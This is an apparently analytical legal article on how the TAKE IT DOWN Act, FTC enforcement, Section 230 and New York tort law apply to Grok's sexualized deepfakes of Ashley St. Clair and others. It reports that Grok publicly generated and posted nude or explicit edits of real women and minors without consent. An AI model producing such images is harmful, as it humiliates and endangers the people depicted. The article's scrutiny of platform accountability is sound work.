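| --- | --- | --- |
| Sunday 4 January, 8 p.m. | 0 | X receives the request |
| Monday 5 January, 8 p.m. | 24 | X should act as soon as possible, but the limit has not passed |
| Tuesday 6 January, 8 p.m. | 48 | Deadline |
| Sunday 11 January, 8 p.m. | 168 | If the picture is still public, X is 120 hours late |

NBC News checked on the Monday evening, so the pictures it found online would still have been within the 48-hour limit even if St. Clair had sent a valid request for each of them the night before. Her complaint makes a far more serious allegation, that much of the content stayed public for more than seven days.

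If she was counting from the moment Grok posted an image, X's deadline depends on when she reported it. If she reported it three days after it appeared, the seventh day would be 96 hours after her request, and X would be 48 hours late. X would still have been within the deadline on the seventh day only if she had waited at least five days to report the image.

Each picture would also have had its own deadline. A request on Sunday could not cover a picture that Grok made the following Wednesday. If St. Clair had reported that picture at 8 p.m. on Wednesday, X would have had until 8 p.m. on Friday to remove it.

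### Finding identical copies

A repost on X generally points to the original post, so deleting the original removes the picture from all its reposts. If someone saves the picture and uploads it again, that is a separate post and stays up. The duty to look for copies matters mainly for these uploads.

The Act awkwardly requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to "identify" copies that are already "known". X could argue that a copy is known only if an employee or one of its systems has already come across it, but that would leave little to identify. The FTC reads the duty more broadly, telling companies in its guidance that people "do not need to report duplicate images" and that platforms must find and remove them within the 48 hours. The guidance also repeats the statute's language about reasonable efforts, so a platform that searched properly and missed a copy should not be in violation.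 The FTC's reading makes better sense of "identify", though a court could decide that it gives too little weight to "known".

Platforms can look for copies by hashing, which means turning each file into a short code and comparing the codes. Exact hashing computes the code from the file's data, so identical files always match and different files almost never do. But changing a single pixel produces an unrelated code, so exact hashing misses any copy that somebody has cropped, resized, saved again at lower quality or captured in a screenshot.

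Perceptual hashing computes a code from what a picture looks like. In a very simple version, software shrinks the picture to a small grid and compares the brightness of each square with the average. If a grid has four squares with brightness 200, 50, 180 and 90, the average is 130. Writing 1 for each square above the average and 0 for each one below it gives the code 1010. If someone brightens the whole picture by 10, the four values and their average all rise by 10, so the code is still 1010. Practical systems use longer codes and more elaborate measurements. They count the positions at which two codes differ and treat the pictures as a match if the number is small enough.

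The Act doesn't say whether a resized copy is "identical". It would be odd if cropping a few pixels took a copy outside the duty, and the statute refers to copies of the *depiction*, which suggests that what people see matters more than the data in the file. But Congress could have written "similar" instead. For a company as large as X, relying on exact hashing alone would be hard to call a reasonable effort, because it would miss ordinary screenshots. The same approach might be easier to defend for a small forum run by volunteers.

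StopNCII, a free service run by the British charity SWGfL, uses hashing to help people across several platforms at once. An adult selects the picture on her own phone or computer, which calculates the code, and she sends StopNCII only that code. Participating companies then compare the code with material on their services and can remove a match under their own rules. For images of minors, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children runs a similar service called Take It Down, which is easy to confuse with the Act.

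The FTC advises platforms to "consider" sharing the codes of images they remove with these services and using hashing to block re-uploads. The Act ties the search for copies to the 48 hours after a request, so if somebody uploads the same picture a month later, the woman in it probably has to send another request. Some companies do more. Meta's head of women's safety told Indicator that it uses hashing to find copies of known adult images and to prevent people from sharing new ones.

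### Why a new Grok edit is not a copy

Image generators include a random element, so the same photograph and instruction will usually produce a slightly different picture each time. In January the instructions also varied, as one user might ask for dental floss and the next for a different pose. The results all show the same woman and may come from the same photograph, but no two are identical, so exact hashing would not connect them.

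Perceptual hashing can sometimes match different edits of the same photograph, if Grok changed only the clothes and left the face, background and composition alone. X could set its system to accept looser matches and catch more of these edits. But the original photograph has the same face, background and composition, so a setting loose enough to find every explicit edit could also flag the picture that St. Clair posted herself, as well as bikini edits that the Act does not cover. Li and colleagues describe the opposite weakness, which is that people can edit an image and upload it again to get past the filter. Any threshold will produce some errors of both kinds, and the Act does not require X to search for variants.

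The number of variants can grow quickly. According to KQED, a woman suing as Ohio Doe posted a photograph on 1 January and alleges that Grok publicly posted at least six altered versions over the next two days. A man suing as New Jersey Doe found two altered versions a day after he posted a shirtless photograph. Both say they reported the images to X. If all six of Ohio Doe's pictures had met the definition, she could probably have listed them in one request, because the Act does not limit a request to a single picture, but she could not have included versions that Grok had not yet made.

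At Ohio Doe's rate of three new pictures a day, if she reported each one as soon as it appeared and X took the full 48 hours to remove it, about six would be online at any time. If X took 12 hours, there would be one or two.

*What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (Hindi, 2026) quotes Qiwei Li, lead author of the study of X, on the work of searching for images, documenting them, reporting them and "doing it all again when the content reappears on a new website". StopNCII can reduce that work for copies of an image, but not for new edits.

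### The 2024 audit of X

Li and colleagues ran the best test of how X responds to reports of nude deepfakes. They used AI to create five pictures of fictional women, nude from the waist up, and checked with facial recognition and reverse image searches that none resembled a real person. They then posted all five pictures from each of ten new X accounts, making 50 posts. They reported each post separately, as nonconsensual nudity under X's own policy for five of the accounts and as copyright infringement for the other five, and monitored the posts for 21 days.

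| | Copyright reports | Nonconsensual nudity reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images reported | 25 | 25 |
| Images removed | 25 | 0 |
| Time to removal | About 13 to 25 hours, 20.3 on average | None removed in 21 days |
| Accounts that posted them | All five temporarily suspended | No consequences |

The messages on both forms said that the sender did not consent to the picture being online and wanted X to remove it immediately. The copyright message also claimed ownership and included legal statements, which the researchers added because X had rejected a shorter version in a trial run.

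Twenty-five reports of each kind is a small sample, and the reports were not fully independent. X removed all the copyright-reported pictures of each woman within minutes of each other, so it probably made about five decisions. The difference is still too large to attribute to chance. If we treat the posts as ten groups, one for each woman and type of report, and assume that the type of report made no difference, the chance that the five groups X removed would be exactly the five copyright groups is 1 in 252.

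The reason X treated the reports so differently is less clear. Li told Hindi that X "responds to legal pressure, not to their own stated policies." That is the most natural explanation, since in 2024 X risked nothing comparable to copyright liability by ignoring a report of nonconsensual nudity. But X also required official identification for nudity reports and not for copyright reports, which could have counted against reports from fictional women. The researchers also sent the copyright reports about a week later than the others, though a week seems unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

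The pictures were also unusual. They came from new accounts with few followers and averaged about eight views after three weeks. The posts carried pornographic hashtags on a platform that allows consensual adult content. X might have responded faster to a famous woman's report of a picture that thousands of people had seen. St. Clair told the Washington Post that X deleted some of the images she flagged, so its ordinary reporting system sometimes worked.

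In a trial run before the main study, the researchers posted the same picture twice and reported one of the posts for copyright infringement. X removed that post and left the other up, whether the two came from the same account or different ones. In 2024, X was apparently not looking for identical copies even after accepting a report. Since May 2026, the same behavior after a valid request would be hard to reconcile with the Act.

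The audit also suggests that a copyright complaint might have been a faster route for some of the pictures of St. Clair. A person who takes a selfie normally owns the copyright in it and could argue that an edit infringes it. This would not work for photographs that other people took of her. Li and colleagues add that X gives the sender's name, email and street address to the account that posted the picture, which would put many victims off. For pictures on Grok's account, xAI would have received these details.

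### What is known since May 2026

X began directing users to its new reporting tools when the duty took effect, according to The Dallas Express' *Take It Down Act Enforced*. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have repeated the Michigan researchers' audit with requests under the Act. X does not seem to have published figures on how many of these requests it receives or how long it takes to remove the images.

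A new audit would be hard to design. The Act gives rights to an identifiable individual, and the women in the 2024 pictures did not exist, so a request on their behalf would not be valid. Researchers could use pictures of real volunteers instead, but volunteers who had agreed to the publication could not honestly state that it was nonconsensual. X might not know that such requests were invalid, so its response would still be informative, but it would not prove a violation. Better evidence would probably come from X's own records, or from lawyers and helplines that file requests for real victims and log the times.

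The available evidence is about what people can find on X and in Grok. In June, IBTimes UK reported WIRED's finding that Grok's platform was still hosting sexualized deepfakes of famous women, months after xAI had promised to improve. The report does not establish that any of the women had sent a valid takedown request.

A September experiment by The New York Times is more relevant to copies. Hutchinson (2026), in *X continues to host CSAM content*, reports that the newspaper found users still sharing child sexual abuse material on X, including material that authorities had previously flagged. Platforms have had hash databases of such material for years and can check uploads against them before anyone sees them, without having to ask about consent. If X misses known images under those conditions, there is reason to doubt that it reliably finds copies of an adult's picture within 48 hours.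 This evidence is limited, because users may have altered the files enough to avoid a match, and the experiment did not test requests under the Act.

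## When the removal duty began and who can enforce it

Section 3 of the Act did not require X to act on anything St. Clair sent it in January 2026, even if one of her messages had contained every required element, because the removal duty began on 19 May 2026, 124 days after she sued. Congress named only the FTC as an enforcer, and by early December the agency did not appear to have announced a Section 3 case against any platform.

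### Why the January reports came too early

Section 3 does not set a separate start date for the 48-hour deadline, but the deadline applies only to requests made through a platform's removal process, and Congress gave platforms a year to set one up. During that year, a platform that had not yet built the process could not miss the deadline.

This wording supports only a weak argument that X's ordinary reporting tool was already such a process in January. An ordinary report had no signature or good-faith statement, and this reading would perversely penalize platforms that offered a reporting tool early while sparing those that offered nothing.

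Early in 2026, a group of state attorneys general urged xAI to honor removal requests. The D.C. Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* says federal law would require this once the Act "becomes enforceable in May 2026". So if X left pictures of St. Clair up for more than seven days in January, as she alleges, the delay did not violate Section 3, because the removal duty had not yet taken effect.

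### Old images and new requests

The removal duty can apply to a picture that Grok posted in January if the picture was still on X after 19 May. The duty depends on when the platform receives a valid request, and Congress made no exception for older posts. If St. Clair had sent X a valid request for such a picture at noon on 19 May, X would have had until noon on 21 May to remove it.

If X objected that this applies the Act retroactively, it would probably lose. Courts presume that a new law attaches no new consequences to past conduct, but Section 3 penalizes the failure to remove the picture after a request, and that failure would have come after the duty began. The Supreme Court held in *Landgraf* (1994) that a law is not retroactive merely because a case involves earlier events.

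FTC commissioner Mark Meador seemed to take the same view. In March, a reporter for CyberScoop's *The FTC’s AI portfolio is about to get bigger* (2026) asked him how the removal provisions might apply to the many images in which Grok had undressed people. He replied that the agency had to wait for May, and that if companies then left the content up, "we would get the complaints and then we would go after them". He did not suggest that the age of the pictures would matter, but a remark to a reporter does not bind the agency.

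CyberScoop also paraphrases him as saying that the FTC can't act against a company until it receives formal complaints. The Act contains no such condition, and the FTC can open an investigation on its own initiative.

St. Clair would still have needed to send a new request, because a January report did not become valid on 19 May. X allegedly emailed her that it had found no violation, but that finding would not have settled the new request, since X had presumably applied its own rules and not the Act's definition.

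### The FTC's powers

Under the Act, a failure "to reasonably comply" with the removal duty counts as breaking an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. This matters because the FTC generally can't get a civil penalty for a first offense if the company's unfair conduct broke no rule. When a company does break a rule, the FTC can seek a penalty if the company knew or should have known that the rule prohibited its conduct. X would struggle to claim that it didn't know, because FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had written to it about Section 3 eight days before the duty began.

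The FTC can also ask a court to order a platform to fix its removal process. To seek civil penalties, it ordinarily has to offer the case to the Justice Department first, and can sue on its own if the department does not act within 45 days.

Civil penalties go to the US Treasury, not to the person in the picture. It is less clear whether the FTC could also obtain compensation for her. At an April Senate hearing, Meador described the agency's case against Aylo, the company behind Pornhub, which the FTC had accused of distributing child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual sexual material (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). The FTC won restrictions on Aylo's future conduct but could not obtain what Meador said would have been millions of dollars for victims. This was because the Supreme Court had ended the FTC's use of the provision it relied on for refunds in 2021.

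Section 3 may offer a way around that problem. A separate part of the FTC Act lets the agency seek damages for people injured by a rule violation. Ferguson made the general point at the same hearing that a rule would let him return money to consumers in cases where he otherwise could not. Nobody appears to have tested this for a removal request. A court would also find it much harder to put a dollar value on the harm from a humiliating picture staying up five more days than to refund a purchase.

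### No express right to sue

If X ignored a valid request from St. Clair, she could complain to the FTC but could not force the agency to act. Section 3 does not expressly allow the person depicted to sue the platform. Courts rarely infer such a right, especially when Congress has named an agency as the enforcer. She could still seek damages under other laws.

The Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act one day before California announced its investigation of xAI and two days before St. Clair sued, according to CyberScoop. The bill would let victims sue over sexually explicit deepfakes, but it would not let them enforce the 48-hour removal deadline.

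State attorneys general have no express role under Section 3 either, though Congress gave them one in the children's online privacy law, which the FTC also enforces. They can use their own states' laws. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia sued several of Musk's companies in November 2026. According to Dupré, the states allege that the companies misled consumers about the safety of their AI products and failed to stop the spread of nonconsensual nude images on X.

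Because only the FTC can enforce the removal duty, platforms avoid thousands of private lawsuits over individual posts. But a victim whose removal request is ignored depends on the FTC's willingness to pursue the platform.

### What counts as one violation

The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, but Section 3 does not say how to count violations. Suppose St. Clair had sent X one valid request to remove three explicit pictures after the duty began. Suppose also that X knew of two other identical copies of each picture, nine posts in all, and removed everything five days after the deadline.

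| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The request | 1 | $53,088 |
| Each picture | 3 | $159,264 |
| Each post, including copies | 9 | $477,792 |
| Each picture, each day | 15 | $796,320 |
| Each post, each day | 45 | $2,388,960 |

The highest total is 45 times the lowest. CyberScoop's *Here’s how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* warns that penalties could grow quickly if a platform keeps several copies of a flagged image online, which assumes that each copy counts separately.

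The fourth row seems to be the best reading. Under the FTC Act, each day of a "continuing failure to comply" with a rule is a separate violation, and leaving a picture up after the deadline fits that description well. Section 3 also refers to "the" depiction in the singular, which suggests counting violations by picture rather than by request. How to count copies is less clear, because the platform only has to make reasonable efforts to find and remove them. If X never looked for the copies, a court might count one failure per picture rather than one per copy.

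All of these figures are maximums. A judge has to consider how culpable the company was, its history of similar conduct and its ability to pay, among other things.

The daily rule matters even more for a platform with no removal process. A site that still lacked one on 5 December would have been in violation for 200 days since 19 May, which comes to $10.6 million even if nobody had sent it a request.

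That would ruin a small site, but a company of X's size could afford it. Kaylee Williams, a doctoral researcher at Columbia University, told Gizmodo that companies might "simply absorb the costs of noncompliance". Gizmodo compares the Act with the United Kingdom's online safety law, under which fines can reach 10% of a company's qualifying worldwide revenue. For a company with $1 billion in qualifying revenue, the British maximum is $100 million, and the FTC would have to prove about 1,884 violations to reach the same amount.

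### The FTC's record up to December 2026

The agency prepared for the new duty in public. In May 2025, CyberScoop (2025) reported, Ferguson described to lawmakers the new technology, staff and infrastructure that enforcement would need, although the FTC's proposed budget stayed flat at $425.7 million. Its main public steps under Section 3 came a year later:

- **11 May 2026.** Ferguson wrote to 15 companies, including X, Meta, Reddit and TikTok. Grande (2026), in *FTC Warns Meta, Others To Abide By Anti-Revenge Porn Law*, gives the date. According to the FTC, the letters set out the Act's definitions, requirements and penalties.
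- **19 May.** Enforcement began, and the FTC (2026) opened a website where people can report a platform that ignores a valid request or has no removal process.
- **20 May.** The FTC sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" services that appeared to have no removal process, and urged them to "immediately come into compliance".
- **23 September.** A consumer alert, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), explained what to do if a picture is still up after 48 hours.

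The list of 15 companies includes X but not xAI. That fits the Act's focus on hosts but leaves open whether the FTC regards the stand-alone Grok app as a covered platform. The letters to the nudify services suggest the agency is willing to apply Section 3 to image generators, at least if the pictures appear on the service's own platform. The FTC did not publicly name the 12 recipients (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites*, 2026), so outsiders can't easily check whether they complied.

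On the day enforcement began, the FTC (2026) said it was "actively monitoring compliance, investigating violations", but did not name any company. Members of Congress wrote to Ferguson that day to ask what resources the agency had devoted to investigations and what problems it was seeing among platforms, according to Capitol Releases.

As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have announced an investigation of X or xAI under Section 3, or sued any platform for violating it. FTC investigations are usually confidential, so one may be under way, and six and a half months is a short time to investigate a large company and bring a case. The lack of a lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that the agency has decided not to act against X, but it means no platform has yet had to defend a missed deadline in court.

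Other federal cases on related subjects are easy to mistake for enforcement of Section 3. In October the FTC (2026) brought an ordinary deception case against a company that it accused of falsely promising to identify sextortionists and stop their attacks. The same month, the Justice Department's *International law enforcement operation leads to seizure of websites* (2026) announced the seizure of two sites used to distribute child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images. Neither that seizure nor the department's seizure of deepfake sites in June depended on whether a site had missed a 48-hour deadline.

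Campaigners had wanted the FTC to move against xAI much earlier. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked regulators in January to "immediately and publicly open investigations", renewing a request from August 2025. NCOSE, a group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, also urged the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate X. The FTC could have acted without Section 3, using its general authority over unfair and deceptive practices, but it would have had to show that xAI's conduct met that broad standard. Under Section 3, it can check whether a platform met a specific deadline.

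### Whether Section 230 blocks the FTC

Section 230 could defeat even a well-documented case. Courts have generally treated the decision to remove a user's post or leave it up as a publisher's decision, which Section 230 protects. A penalty for leaving a post up therefore looks much like the liability the statute forbids.

Congress did not say whether the Act or Section 230 prevails. The Congressional Research Service expects a platform to argue that the Act leaves its Section 230 immunity intact. The platform could point out that Congress amended Section 230 in 2018 when it wanted to expose websites to more liability for sex trafficking, but did not do so in the Act. Courts are also reluctant to find that a later law has implicitly repealed part of an earlier one.

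The FTC might reply that the Act does that for violations of Section 3. Its best argument is that covered platforms are mainly forums for other people's content. If Section 230 protected them whenever they left that content up, the FTC could not enforce the 48-hour deadline against the services Congress wrote it for.

A platform could answer that Section 3 would still have some effect. The FTC could penalize a forum that had no removal process, because providing a form and explaining it does not involve publishing anyone's content. It could also pursue sites that make their own images. Judges try to read two statutes so that both have effect, and this reading would do that, at least formally. But X would then have to provide a form and could ignore the requests people sent through it. Congress is very unlikely to have intended that, so the FTC has the better argument, though the presumption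 against silent repeals makes the outcome far from certain.

Earlier cases don't settle the question. The Congressional Research Service notes that companies have raised Section 230 as a defense against the government's consumer protection claims, with mixed results. In 2016 a federal appeals court rejected the defense from LeadClick, an advertising company that helped develop deceptive fake news pages. In 2024 a trial court accepted it from Stratics, a telecommunications company. Neither case involved a removal duty that Congress created after Section 230.

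Grok's pictures should be a better test case for the FTC than pictures that users upload, because xAI's software makes them. But X Corp. is legally separate from the companies that develop Grok, so it could claim that even Grok's pictures come from someone else. The FTC would answer that X built the chatbot into its service and so helped create the content. That answer is fairly strong, but the FTC would need evidence of what each company did.

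### Concerns about selective enforcement

The FTC cannot pursue every missed deadline, so it has to choose its targets. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that she was "very concerned about the FTC and its ability to fairly enforce this law". Her concern was partly about capacity. She said the agency had no experience regulating content moderation and would need human and technical resources comparable to those of the major social networks.

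Others worry that an agency loyal to the president could use the Act against platforms that host his critics, which would add to the free-speech problems of the removal process itself. It could also go easy on companies whose owners he favors. Leniency toward X is an obvious concern because Musk worked in the Trump administration in early 2025.

By law, the FTC has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. At the time of the April 2026 hearing, it had two commissioners, Ferguson and Meador, both Republicans. President Trump had fired the two Democrats in March 2025, and both remaining commissioners said he had the power to do so. Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, accused Ferguson of acting as "the president's political enforcer with a federal badge", citing the agency's interest in gender-affirming care rather than the Act.

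Earlier in the hearing, Senator Andy Kim asked Ferguson whether Trump or anyone in his administration had told him to take up or drop particular cases, and Ferguson said no. He told another senator that the agency would enforce the law vigorously and "without fear" against bad actors. But when Markey asked whether he had discussed specific investigations with the White House, Ferguson said only that he had discussed "policy questions" with its advisers and would not disclose his conversations with the president. He also told Kim that he follows the president's lawful orders, so his denial of past instructions offers little assurance about future ones.

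On 15 May, four days before the removal duty began, X asked the FTC to end or modify a 2022 privacy order that requires the company to report regularly to the agency, according to Budington's *EFF and Allies* (2026). Tech Times' *X Petitions FTC to End Twitter Privacy Order* (2026) reports that X argues the order hinders its work on AI, and that the FTC opened the request to public comment on 3 June. There is no evidence that the request has affected the FTC's enforcement of the Act.

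There is too little public evidence to tell whether the FTC treats X differently from other platforms. Ferguson warned X along with its competitors, but a warning letter commits the agency to very little. Figures on how many complaints the FTC has received about each platform, and what it did about them, would be much better evidence, but the agency does not appear to have published any.

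## The claims St. Clair brought in court

Section 3 does not expressly give the person in a picture a right to sue, so St. Clair relied on older law about dangerous products and careless conduct. Most of her case concerns how xAI built Grok. Her reports matter mainly as evidence of what xAI knew, and they help some of her claims much more than others.

### The causes of action

MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026) lists the claims in St. Clair's original complaint as defective design, manufacturing defect, marketing defect, negligence and unjust enrichment, "among others". The Verge adds public nuisance. The press accounts don't cover whether the amended complaint of 23 January changed the list. They also don't mention intentional infliction of emotional distress, although it would fit her allegations. Jane Doe pleaded that claim in the California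 class action against xAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*.

Three of these claims look weak. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design, such as a loose bolt in a new car, and Grok seems to have worked as xAI built it. A marketing defect is usually a missing warning, but a warning would probably not have stopped a user who wanted to humiliate St. Clair. For unjust enrichment, she would have to show that xAI gained something at her expense that it should in fairness return, and it is hard to say how much xAI earned from pictures of her.

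### Design defect

In New York, a product has a design defect if it is not reasonably safe and its dangers outweigh its usefulness, Baldocchi explains, citing a 2014 decision of the state's highest court. St. Clair must also show that the design was a substantial factor in causing her injury. She does not have to prove that anyone at xAI meant to harm her.

A plaintiff normally has to point to a safer design that was feasible, and this is one of St. Clair's better points. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the prompts that Reuters tried, and X restricted the Grok account on 14 January. A federal rule of evidence stops plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove that a product was defective, but they can use the fix to show that a safer design was possible if the company disputes that. X's restriction may have been incomplete. St. Clair's lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, said in The Journal's *Her Client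 Was Deepfaked. She Says xAI Is to Blame* (2026), a Wall Street Journal podcast, that she has new images of her client that Grok made on 15 January.

St. Clair's reports give this claim limited support, because courts judge a design as of the moment the product leaves the seller, and she first objected after Grok's image editing was already public. Earlier warnings, such as the Consumer Federation of America's request for an investigation in August 2025, are better evidence that xAI could foresee the harm. She could reply that Grok never leaves the seller, because it runs on xAI's servers and the company can change it at any time. If a court accepts that argument, her objection of 4 January supports the claim for every picture Grok made of her afterwards.

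She also has to persuade a court that Grok is a product. Courts disagree about whether software qualifies, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability claim proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI after a teenager's suicide. Her type of injury is another difficulty because courts developed product liability for physical injuries and property damage. In a statement attached to the lawsuit and quoted by Newsday, she describes "serious pain and mental distress" and says she lives in fear of the people who view the images.

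### Negligence

For negligence, St. Clair must show that xAI owed her a duty of care and that its carelessness caused her injury. Her reports are most useful for this claim, because before 4 January xAI could say that it knew of a general problem but not of any danger to her in particular. Once she had publicly refused consent, it was foreseeable that users would ask for more pictures of her. Blocking further edits of one well-known woman's photographs seems a reasonable step to expect of a careful company.

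St. Clair's reports can't make xAI liable for what it did before it received them. If, for example, Grok had posted five pictures of her before her first objection and twenty afterwards, she could use the objection to claim for the twenty and for the time the first five stayed up after it. To claim for the original posting of those five, she would have to rely on xAI's general knowledge of what Grok was doing.

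Duty is the harder element. New York courts are reluctant to hold one party responsible for controlling others, and xAI will presumably say that anonymous users chose to target St. Clair. Her answer is that she is suing over what xAI's own software did in response to those users. She also has to show that her messages reached xAI itself, since a reply to Grok's account may have reached only a language model, and a report to X may have reached only X Corp.

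### Emotional distress and public nuisance

Intentional infliction of emotional distress, if St. Clair pleads it, requires extreme and outrageous conduct, severe distress, and either intent to cause that distress or disregard of a substantial probability of causing it. Ignored reports could be strong evidence of the last element, because a defendant who continued after being asked to stop would struggle to claim ignorance of the harm.

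The main difficulty with the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress is proving that xAI's conduct was outrageous enough. In 1993, New York's highest court said that every such claim it had considered had failed on this point. Making sexual pictures of a woman who has refused, and publishing them, is more likely than most conduct to meet the standard. But xAI would argue that a company with an inadequate filter is careless at worst, and that any malice came from the users.

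Public nuisance law normally covers problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. Goldberg told The Journal that it suits Grok "beautifully" because xAI was harming large numbers of people in a public space, on a service that has long called itself the internet's public square. St. Clair's reports could show that xAI knew the harm was continuing, but proving knowledge isn't the main obstacle to this claim.

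To win on public nuisance, St. Clair has to show interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road. A woman's interest in not appearing in fake sexual pictures is individual, even if many other women have the same interest. New York also requires a private plaintiff to have suffered a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's, and emphasizing the millions of other images makes St. Clair's own injury look more ordinary. She could point to Grok's broken promises and her lost income on X, but public nuisance is probably the weakest of her main claims.

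### Punitive damages

Punitive damages punish a defendant for conduct much worse than carelessness. St. Clair's lawyers seem to be making a case for them in the complaint, which MLex quotes as alleging that xAI chose to "willfully turn a blind eye and even celebrate" sexual exploitation.

In New York, a plaintiff generally has to show that a senior manager ordered, took part in or approved the conduct, not just that an employee behaved badly. X's email finding "no violation" might have come from a junior moderator or from software, and it can be read in xAI's favor as an honest mistake in applying the rules. Evidence that executives saw complaints like St. Clair's and decided to leave the feature running would be far more damaging. Goldberg told The Journal that she wants to know "what happened in the boardroom" and how much longer the company kept the product available after it learned of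 the harm. She can find out only if the case lasts long enough for her to demand internal documents.

### The Section 230 defense

xAI's lawyers have said in a court filing that Section 230 requires dismissal, according to The Journal. St. Clair's answer can be set out in five steps:

1. Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider". It does not protect a service's own content.
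2. A content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Two parties can therefore both be providers of the same picture.
3. The user supplied an instruction and chose a photograph, but Grok generated the altered picture, including a body that the photograph did not show.
4. xAI built Grok and runs it, so xAI is responsible at least in part for creating what Grok generates.
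5. The pictures were therefore xAI's own content, and Section 230 does not protect the company from claims about them.

The statute settles the first two steps, so xAI has to contest the third or fourth. Its best reply is probably that Grok is a tool. Many courts ask whether a service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful, and do not hold it responsible merely for offering neutral tools that someone misused. On this view, the user decided whom to undress and how far, and Grok did the same job as photo-editing software, but faster.

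Goldberg rejects the comparison. She told The Journal that typing a prompt is different from creating an image, and that even if the user is also contributing, "that doesn't mean that Grok isn't". She seems to have the better argument. A person with a photo editor has to draw the missing body, whereas a Grok user types a few words and Grok generates it. The generated body is what makes the picture harmful. xAI would have a stronger case if a user uploaded a finished deepfake and asked Grok only to brighten it.

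Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a 2023 oral argument, though not in a ruling, that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content. *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* (Swift, 2026) said it was still an open question whether a generative model is a creator or just a host. In ABA Journal's *Should AI companies be held liable for deepfakes?*, the Toronto lawyer David Himelfarb says of the hosting defense, "That defense is falling apart." His claim is premature, because no court appears to have decided the question in a Grok deepfake case by early December 2026.

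#### Suing over the design

Goldberg's second approach is to sue over a product's design instead of its content. She tried it against the dating app Grindr in 2017, for a man whose ex-boyfriend had set up fake profiles of him, and lost at every level. She had more success against Omegle, a video chat site that paired strangers, including children with adult predators. That case settled, and the site shut down. Grok is a much better target than Grindr was, because Grok itself made the pictures of St. Clair, while a user wrote the Grindr profiles. Goldberg calls this one of the best arguments she has ever had against Section 230.

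If xAI wins on Section 230, St. Clair cannot rely on the reports it ignored. Since a 1997 appeals court decision about AOL, courts have mostly held that a service keeps this protection even after someone tells it about unlawful content. The reports can prove that xAI knew about the pictures, but that knowledge helps her only if the pictures count as xAI's own content or if the design claim falls outside Section 230.

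Courts have sometimes made an exception for promises. In 2009 a federal appeals court let a woman sue Yahoo over an employee's promise to remove nude pictures and fake profiles that her ex-boyfriend had posted. The court reasoned that her claim was about the broken promise, not publication. St. Clair also received promises, but they came from a chatbot, and she would have to show that she relied on them, which would be difficult because she kept objecting throughout the weekend. The press accounts do not list such a claim.

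#### Other suits that could settle the question

Another Grok case may produce the first ruling. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) discusses a suit by three Tennessee teenagers who allege that Grok turned photographs of them into child sexual abuse material. Jane Doe's *Class Action Complaint* alleges that "Grok itself disseminated" the images through public posts, another attempt to show that xAI did more than host them. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh's suit also names X Corp., so a court could have to decide whether the network can treat Grok's images as content created by someone else.

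xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on nudification tools has also produced rulings, but on different grounds. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), xAI sued on 27 July, more than eleven weeks after the law's enactment and five days before it was due to take effect. The judge twice refused to block the law, and in the second decision said that a company in real fear of irreparable harm would have acted sooner. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that an appeals court has put the law on hold, apparently after those refusals.

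### Could the Act set the standard of care?

In negligence cases, lawyers sometimes borrow the standard of care from a statute. If a driver runs a red light and hits someone, the injured person can rely on the traffic law to show that the driver was careless. St. Clair might want to use the 48-hour deadline in the same way.

St. Clair can't base a negligence per se claim directly on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, because the doctrine requires a violation and the Act's removal duty had not yet begun when she made her requests. A court might also hesitate to let private plaintiffs use negligence law to enforce the duty, since Congress gave its enforcement to the FTC.

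She could still offer the Act as evidence of what was reasonable. By January, Congress had decided that platforms could remove such pictures within 48 hours, and X had known of the coming deadline for almost eight months. xAI would reply that Congress gave platforms a year because they needed one. That is a fair reason for taking time to build a formal request process, but a less convincing one for not deleting a picture that the company's own chatbot had posted and that the woman in it had already identified.

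X's own practice would probably be better evidence. A jury could infer from X's quick response to the copyright reports in the 2024 audit that it was able to act within about a day when it wanted to. Neither that audit nor Section 3 would help with the design claim, because both concern removing pictures, not whether Grok should have made them.

The Act's criminal ban was already in force in January, so xAI could have violated it. But St. Clair would have to prove that xAI *knowingly* published an image that met the statutory definition. The same evidence would also show that xAI had been careless, so she would have little need for the Act to make that point.

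### The move to Texas

Almost all the court decisions in St. Clair's case so far concern where it should be heard. The case went to Judge Andrew Carter when xAI moved it to federal court in Manhattan. Within days he refused St. Clair's request for a temporary restraining order but ordered xAI to explain why he should not grant her relief. He also asked why the case should not go to Texas, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026).

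Carter later ordered the transfer. St. Clair asked the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, for a writ of mandamus, an unusual order directing a lower court to correct a serious error. She also asked Carter to keep the case in New York until the appeals court ruled. He refused in July because she had not shown that her petition was likely to succeed, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

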